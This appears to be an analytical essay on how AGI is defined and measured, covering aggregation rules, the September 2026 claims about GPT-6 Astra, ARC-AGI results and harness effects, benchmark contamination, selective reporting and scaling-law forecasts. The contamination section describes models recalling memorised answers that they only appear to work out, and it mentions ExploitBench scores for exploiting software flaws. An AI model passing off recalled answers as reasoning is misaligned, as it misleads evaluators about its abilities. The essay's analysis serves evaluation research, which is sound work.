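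Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, not by the skills it already has. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. In the latest version of the tests, the foundation measures efficiency by counting the moves a player needs to complete each level of an unfamiliar game. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But efficiency can also mean learning from little data, and Astra had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Critics also object that skill at abstract puzzles may not carry over to much else.

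Some people would drop the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against treating AGI as the goal of AI research, and Toner calls the word almost useless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. The philosophical argument for dropping it is that "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, so people who disagree about which abilities are worth having will disagree about what is intelligent, and test results can't settle that disagreement. People who follow AI research would lose little if specific abilities, such as storing new memories or doing a particular job, were reported separately instead. But governments and companies that have put "AGI" into policies and contracts still need a way to apply it.

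### How to combine the scores

A definition of AGI that combines scores for several abilities into one number needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. Which mean is appropriate depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another.

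Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that it lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. People who cannot form new memories struggle with many tasks that are not memory tests, and an engine is no better than the part that limits it. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

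AGI*ₚ* = [(*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores in the *n* domains. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean when *p* is 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. As *p* falls, weak domains lower the result more, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score. The system with nine scores of 90% and one of 0% gets 81% when *p* is 1, 73% when it is 0.5, 31% when it is 0.1, and 0% when it is 0 or below.

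Fourati averages the results over the whole range of *p*, from −1 to 1. The imaginary system then scores about a third, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The choice of average also affects how large an improvement appears. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of 0% on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

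Fourati's measure usefully exposes an assumption that a plain average hides, but it relies on assumptions of its own. The range from −1 to 1 is a choice. Fourati also replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula workable, so the paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, not 0%. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that figure. Splitting the domains more finely also lowers the score, because it uncovers more zeros. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 5% when calculated as the geometric mean of its five parts. Fourati points out that GPT-5's overall score of 24% on the measure is closer than its arithmetic mean to its results on the second ARC-AGI test, which were at most about 18%. However, percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance, and later models quickly mastered that test.

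The strict averages can also score people too low. A well-educated person who is deaf might score close to zero in auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then rate that person far below AGI. A good rule would have to distinguish weaknesses that severely impair a mind from those that don't, and neither the equal weights of Hendrycks and colleagues nor Fourati's exponent does this.

### Which definitions can settle a claim?

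Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, compares definitions by asking whether independent judges could use them to decide that AGI has arrived. Each definition gets a grade of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Test:** whether competent people could turn it into a test that a system might fail.
- **Breadth:** whether it demands a wide range of abilities, fixed before anyone sees the results.
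- **Autonomy:** whether it makes clear if a system must set its own goals or need only respond to requests.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the standard, such as the median adult or the expert, that a system has to reach.
- **Stability:** whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, with changes that apply only to future results.

The grades are not added into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements they are meant to reveal. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who declares that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the definition. The audit matters because a company can write a clear definition and still be a poor judge of its own success. For example, OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft reportedly left OpenAI to decide when it had reached AGI.

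Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a typical claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, on a favourable choice of tasks |
| Economic work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence from jobs |
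| Depth and breadth (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
| Ten psychometric domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim could be confirmed only under the definition based on task performance. The people who would drop the term offer no threshold, so they gave no verdict. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult". Under a task-based definition, beating such an adult at many separate tasks may be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require a system to match the adult in every domain, and GPT-5 does not meet that requirement because it scored zero for memory storage.

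Aguilera Briones calls this a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. The same person chose the definitions, graded them and wrote the claim, combining common arguments without quoting anyone. No one has checked whether other judges would give the same grades. The author also discloses a professional interest, since the paper supports a wider research programme on how countries can control the technology they import. The task-based definition is the author's own reconstruction, whereas the others come from published sources, so its poor grades partly result from the author's wording.

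The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one of them needs revision. The claim could not be certified under the learning-efficiency definition because the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy. That reason no longer holds, given Astra's results on the newer test.

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back on this period as when someone created AGI, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI.

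On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and wrote that another 400,000 were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns in AI development to become common.

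Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that Huang had already made the same claim in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. The standard then was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Huang did not mention that standard in September, and as Roytburg points out, nobody had yet seen Astra build such a company.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Brockman was only a little clearer. The Next Web reports that he relied on OpenAI's other description of AGI, as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

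On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These included Turing's imitation game, Goertzel's robot student, the coffee test (a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house) and Nils Nilsson's employment test (machines have to do ordinary human jobs). The society found strong results in mathematics, software and unfamiliar games. But nobody had tested Astra on some other abilities, and for the imitation game the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test of AGI.

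The society also asked what counts as one system. In the same week, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have found it alone.

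Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general:

1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot and the characters' motives.
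2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the author leaves unsaid.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
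7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI systems will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if they can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Some tailoring to each task is fair, but ten separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking so that the result would not depend on robotics.

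Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a test of what a well-educated adult can do, but ordinary adults could do only four of them. Marcus and Brundage say that two of the tasks require an expert and four push the limits of the most capable humans. Anyone who scores eight must complete at least two of those last four, which hardly any human could do. The list is therefore a reasonable way to confirm general intelligence but a poor way to rule it out. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth task, and its success at unfamiliar puzzle games is relevant to the fourth, but the bet requires much wider ability for both.

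Other assessments of Astra reached opposite conclusions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted the claim. The consultancy had defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. At the lowest stage of this definition, a system works effectively in one domain under close supervision, carries out linked tasks over several days, notices gaps in its own knowledge, and refines its actions using memory and self-criticism. Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria in advance, but a system that is effective in only one domain is not general in the usual sense. By Forrester's own account, Astra only just crosses the threshold for learning, and it loses what it has learned when a session ends.

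Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, rejected the claim. He told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but his test is the strictest way to combine scores, because it rates a system by its worst ability. Most adults would also fail it, since children beat them at some things.

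### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human. The Marcus–Brundage tasks are open to that complaint, because a person can have general intelligence without ever winning a Nobel Prize. But Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra, since the bet is twenty months older than the model. A fairer criticism is that Marcus also co-authored the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which sets a much lower standard, but chose the higher one when he answered Huang.

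In April 2026, when leading models were failing ARC Prize's new games, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, Astra closed most of the performance gap, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The two statements are consistent. If every AGI can solve the games, a system that fails them is not AGI, but a system that passes may still lack something else that AGI requires. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

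Still, if failing a test is evidence that a system is not AGI, passing it must be evidence that it is. ARC Prize largely accepts this. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and admits that it had expected the number of moves to keep separating humans from AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also calls the system impressive but denies that its success on the puzzles proves it is AGI.

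The sceptics' main reply is that the earlier tests measured the wrong thing. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that general intelligence would produce high benchmark scores, but that something less flexible and reliable can produce them too. He cites a finding that only a minority of companies report meaningful returns from AI, which is weak evidence because companies are slow to reorganise their work around any new technology.

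A weakness that critics identified before the latest success, and that remains after it, supports the reply better. Memory is the clearest example. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new information. A year later Forrester, which believes AGI has arrived, found that Astra's learning does not outlast a session. Anyone who cites this weakness is repeating an old demand. The reply is much less convincing when a critic objects to a test only after a machine has passed it and cannot name an ability the test missed.

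Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI, by lowering it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and neither Brockman nor Huang showed that Astra does. Huang's standard of a billion-dollar company was demanding and anyone could have checked it, but he declared success in September without such a company.

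## What AI benchmarks show

Most of the evidence in the dispute over Astra came from benchmarks. Anyone who uses a benchmark score to measure progress towards AGI assumes that a system halfway to general intelligence would score higher than one that has barely started.

### Why partial progress is hard to measure

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), two developers of AGI systems, gave a reason to doubt that assumption in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They began with their colleagues' disagreement over tests such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story or learning any video game from experience. Some thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass such a test, while others thought that a program written for that one test could. The only way to find out was for many people to try hard for a long time.

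Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty of measuring progress toward AGI lies in general intelligence itself. Human-level AGI might need, say, ten components that depend on one another. A system with all ten would match a human, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six could hardly do anything. If a component is also harder to build when it has to cooperate with nine others than when it works alone, then for any given task someone could write a simple program that beats the six-component system. Goertzel and Wigmore call this "tricky cognitive synergy". If they are right, a half-built AGI will lose every test to programs that are not steps toward AGI, and test scores will be misleading until nearly all the components are in place.

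Goertzel and Wigmore offered this as a hypothesis and used the number ten only as an illustration. They concluded that AGI developers need not worry much about impressive intermediate results, because a partial system, like two-thirds of a human brain, may not be much use. That conclusion suited Goertzel, who was building a system of interacting components called OpenCog, although both wrote that they would love to have a rigorous test. Developers can use the argument to excuse the failures of any AGI programme, because if it is right, a nearly finished system would produce poor results, as would a worthless one.

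Goertzel also worked with Adams, Arel and others on *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They thought it "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, because human intelligence is so varied. They also warned that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest. They still wanted milestones, which they arranged in the order of human development from birth to adulthood.

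Language models can solve problems that are very hard for people before they do well on easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Yet it first scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games that people can work out without training, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

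The success of these models also counts against Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis that specialised programs would win every test until AGI was almost complete. OpenAI published results for Astra on about forty tests, from mathematics to office work, and the model did well on many of them. If Astra is a partly complete AGI, the hypothesis is wrong, at least in its strong form. Astra does well on too many different tests to be one of the narrow programs the hypothesis describes. A defender who argues that it is not on the way to AGI would therefore have to name the component it lacks and a task it fails as a result.

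### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to resist both memorised answers and programs written for a single task. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the series.

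Narrow programs led at first, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have predicted. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Programs of this kind dominated for three more years. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with a neural network that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test. Later that year OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, showed that a general model could do well. The foundation regards this as the series' main success, because language models that answer without such reasoning had barely improved at the puzzles as they got larger.

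The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of that year's 1,455 contest teams scored 24%.

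The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few controls but gets no instructions, and has to work out even the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize published 25 of them and made the 110 hidden ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

| Version | Released | Typical time for a person | Early AI scores | Best AI score by November 2026 |
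|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per puzzle | 0% to single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes per game | Below 1% | 100% |

The games' scoring exaggerates small differences. If a person needs *h* moves to complete a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level. A system that needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. A system can therefore score below 1% overall even if it completed more than 1% of the levels.

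ARC Prize states that humans score 100%, but ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Narrow programs led again in a preview contest in 2025. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. The contest favoured persistent search, because its time limit allowed up to 96,000 moves per game and the number of moves only broke ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). When the full test appeared seven months later, with different games and stricter scoring, no leading general model scored above 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and Astra scored much higher in September.

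### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long sessions.

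In the adapter runs, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and plans. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games in that part of the test, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted and another $5 if they solved it. ARC Prize stands by its warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

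The gap between the two scores comes mostly from memory. OpenAI found the problem in July when it examined Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. In long games, it also lost access to its earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory mattered more than effort for Astra too. With the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7%, far above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness.

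The higher score is a fair measure of what people can do with Astra. The adapter contains no information about the games, and a person taking the test would keep their thoughts between moves. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to all customers if testers disclose the settings and the cost. The lower score is better for comparing models. Many news stories set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison.

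When a harness is written for a particular test, part of the intelligence may come from the people who wrote it. A team at Duke University developed one using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model still scored 0% on yet another game. NVIDIA later got Claude Opus 5 to 100% on all the public games with an agent system that it had first used to speed up chip software. NVIDIA cautions that this is not a controlled comparison with the model's official score of 30%. The public games are also easier, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

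The whole system is the right thing to measure when judging what machines can do. The distinction between model and system matters more when judging which approach might lead to AGI. If a model needs a well-designed external memory to learn a new game, its success is evidence for combining components, as Goertzel recommends, as well as for training larger models.

### Exams and paid work

Astra's results vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. On AutomationBench, the software company Zapier's test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. That was the best result in OpenAI's comparison and more than twice Sol's 18.1%.

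The Remote Labor Index tests work that is closer to ordinary employment. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human graders compare the AI agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

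When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* cited this as a sign that AI was struggling to automate remote work. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

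An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it and has one right answer. A freelancer has to interpret a client's brief, produce files that open and work, and notice mistakes, and a single mistake can spoil the job. However, the scores of 97.6% and 41.3% are not on the same scale. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath. A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index isn't the human level either, because a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do a worse job than the first.

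### Whether a test measures what it should

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what people use it to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure the ability to learn unfamiliar things. If it does, models that do better on its games should also do better on other tasks that require learning or adapting. The table compares three models on five tests, using results from the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's launch figures for the rest.

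| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 30.0% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

The three models rank in the same order on the games, on business workflows and on Terminal-Bench Science, in which agents do scientific work on a computer. This is modest support for ARC-AGI-3, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, because chance would produce the same order on any one test a sixth of the time. The order is different for mathematics and for the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the games but barely higher on the index.

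Among models that score near the top on the games, the scores are a poor guide to performance on work tasks. Astra scored 99.9% with its adapter, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But in Anthropic's table, Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score.

A more serious problem with the older versions of ARC-AGI is that a high score on them evidently does not guarantee a general ability to deal with anything new. ARC Prize describes all three versions as tests of adapting to new tasks, yet Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first, 81.7% on the second and 2.6% on the third. A recent DeepSeek model scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.8%. The games in the third version demand exploration, which the grid puzzles in the first two do not, and the standard harness may also have held these models back.

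Even in games, a good score doesn't show how the machine achieved it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a model may need as few moves as a person without having formed the same ideas or revised the same guesses. It proposes changing the task or the evidence to see whether the model's reasoning changes appropriately. A machine can also have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. In the discussion of his 2011 essay, Goertzel gave the example of programs of that time that solved verbal analogies but could do nothing else useful.

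### Contamination and selective reporting

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers that it appears to work out. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents this, because a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. ARC Prize believes that this happened, accidentally or deliberately, with the first two versions of its ARC-AGI test. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as numbers, the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or its colour code.

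OpenAI's cybersecurity results show how much a model's score can depend on whether the test questions are new. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that these flaws had been in the models' training data, so it built a new set from flaws from the previous three months. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, though some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder. The old set made both models look better at new problems than they were. It also hid most of the progress between them, since Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old flaws and about seven times Sol's on the new ones.

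Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. OpenAI's launch figures give each model's highest score at any effort setting. With the adapter, Astra's six scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so the highest was 1.6 points above the average. A difference of that size hardly matters on ARC-AGI-3, but it could matter on DeepSWE, a programming test in the same table, where Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points.

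Some figures also changed after publication. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered results, The Next Web reports. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on the new software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result from an effort level that customers cannot buy. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. But the changes did not all favour OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's scores rose. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that results routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. If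 so, a lead smaller than that does not show that one model is better.

### Success on one new test after another

Each of these faults can explain a single high score, but they don't easily explain why models keep succeeding on tests that researchers design to defeat them. Models took about five years to succeed on the first version of ARC-AGI, about one year on the second and less than six months on the third. In spring 2026, when the best models still scored below 1% on the games, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reports. A critic who attributes every success to training on the test has to explain why that training works faster each time, and why Astra also improved on business workflows and scientific computing.

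This reply is strong, but the three versions are not independent evidence, because Chollet designed all three and each uses coloured grids without language. AI companies can therefore prepare for the format even if they never see the hidden tasks. Five AI companies sponsored the third version's development, according to ARC Prize, although an academic panel audits the scoring. Anthropic did not explain why Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30.2%, and The Decoder considered training aimed at such tasks a plausible factor.

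Scores on each new version's release day also count against the reply. Models that had nearly mastered the second version began the third at almost zero. If their earlier success had come from a fully general ability to learn, they would have started much higher. The rapid rise afterwards shows that developers can quickly extend their systems to a new kind of task. A person scores the first time they play, without a developer's help. The best evidence of generality would be a high score on an unfamiliar kind of test on the day it appears.

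### What a severe test would need

Popper wanted theories to face severe tests. In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's later version of this idea, a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A benchmark for AGI is therefore severe if a system without general intelligence would be very unlikely to do well on it.

Benchmarks must therefore use problems whose answers a system cannot have memorised. In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) recommends "out-of-time" testing, which data scientists use for forecasts. Developers train a system only on material from before a certain date, then ask it to produce work that people produced later. Hawkins's example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier research and required no laboratory. Outsiders cannot retrain a company's model like this, but they can test it on unsolved problems. For instance, Astra helped to prove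 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, so Astra cannot have found the answer in its training data. However, companies choose which successes to announce, so a stricter test would fix the list of unsolved problems beforehand and count the failures.

Specialised programs must also fail the test. Prize contests are a good way to check this because they pay many people to look for shortcuts, which Goertzel and Wigmore thought would be necessary. If a small program wins, the test cannot distinguish a general system from a narrow one. The testers should also fix the model, harness, effort setting and budget in advance and publish every run. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, but it adopted this policy only after seeing how far apart Astra's scores were.

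Finally, the test's designers should make a risky prediction, of the kind Lakatos wanted, about what a successful system will be able to do outside the test. Hawkins suggests a simulated office job that could serve this purpose. The job's rules occasionally conflict, and a good worker would notice this and ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. Versions range from the easiest, where the system is told in advance which rules conflict, to the hardest, where it has to find the conflicts itself.

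A benchmark is likely to be this severe a test only the first time it is used. After the first results, developers know what kind of task to prepare for, and later scores partly reflect that preparation.

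## Trend lines and extrapolation

A single benchmark result shows what a system can do now, while results from several years can form a trend that forecasters extend to estimate when a goal will become achievable. Such an estimate depends on the trend continuing and on the measured quantity leading to the goal. Average life expectancy, for instance, rose for more than a century largely because fewer children died, so more progress of the same kind would not enable anyone to live to 150.

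Armstrong and colleagues point out a weakness in forecasts of AI based on Moore's law. A forecaster picks a level of computing power, uses the law to find the year in which computers will reach it, and predicts AI for that year. Only the forecaster's judgement supports the claim that this much computing power is enough for AI.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws relate a language model's error in predicting text to the resources used to train it. This error, called the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always assigns the correct continuation a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always assigns one quarter.

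In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as computing power grows, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022:

Loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 + *B* ÷ *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became, and *A* and *B* are constants fitted to experiments.

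This work was progressive by Lakatos's standard. Developers had been spending most of their extra computing power on larger models. Hoffmann's team predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computing power. They then built Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and outperformed it. OpenAI later accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

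Scaling laws do not predict particular abilities nearly as well as they predict loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and so little of that text is arithmetic that a model could get much better at sums while its loss hardly changed. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that some abilities remained hard to forecast. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Scaling laws therefore support claims about AGI only to the extent that better text prediction brings general ability with it, as Agüera y Arcas believes it does.

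Scaling laws also relate loss to resources, not to dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on code the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have been wrong within months. The scaling laws could still be correct, because developers may have used more computing power or found better methods. The new slope is also a poor basis for a long forecast, because it covers less than a year.

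### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks something closer to useful work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They calculated it in five steps:

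1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took eight hours.
2. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length.
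3. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each system they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*). When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. They plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance. A straight line on such a plot means that the doubling time is constant.

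The line was nearly straight from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The table shows how horizons have grown since.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
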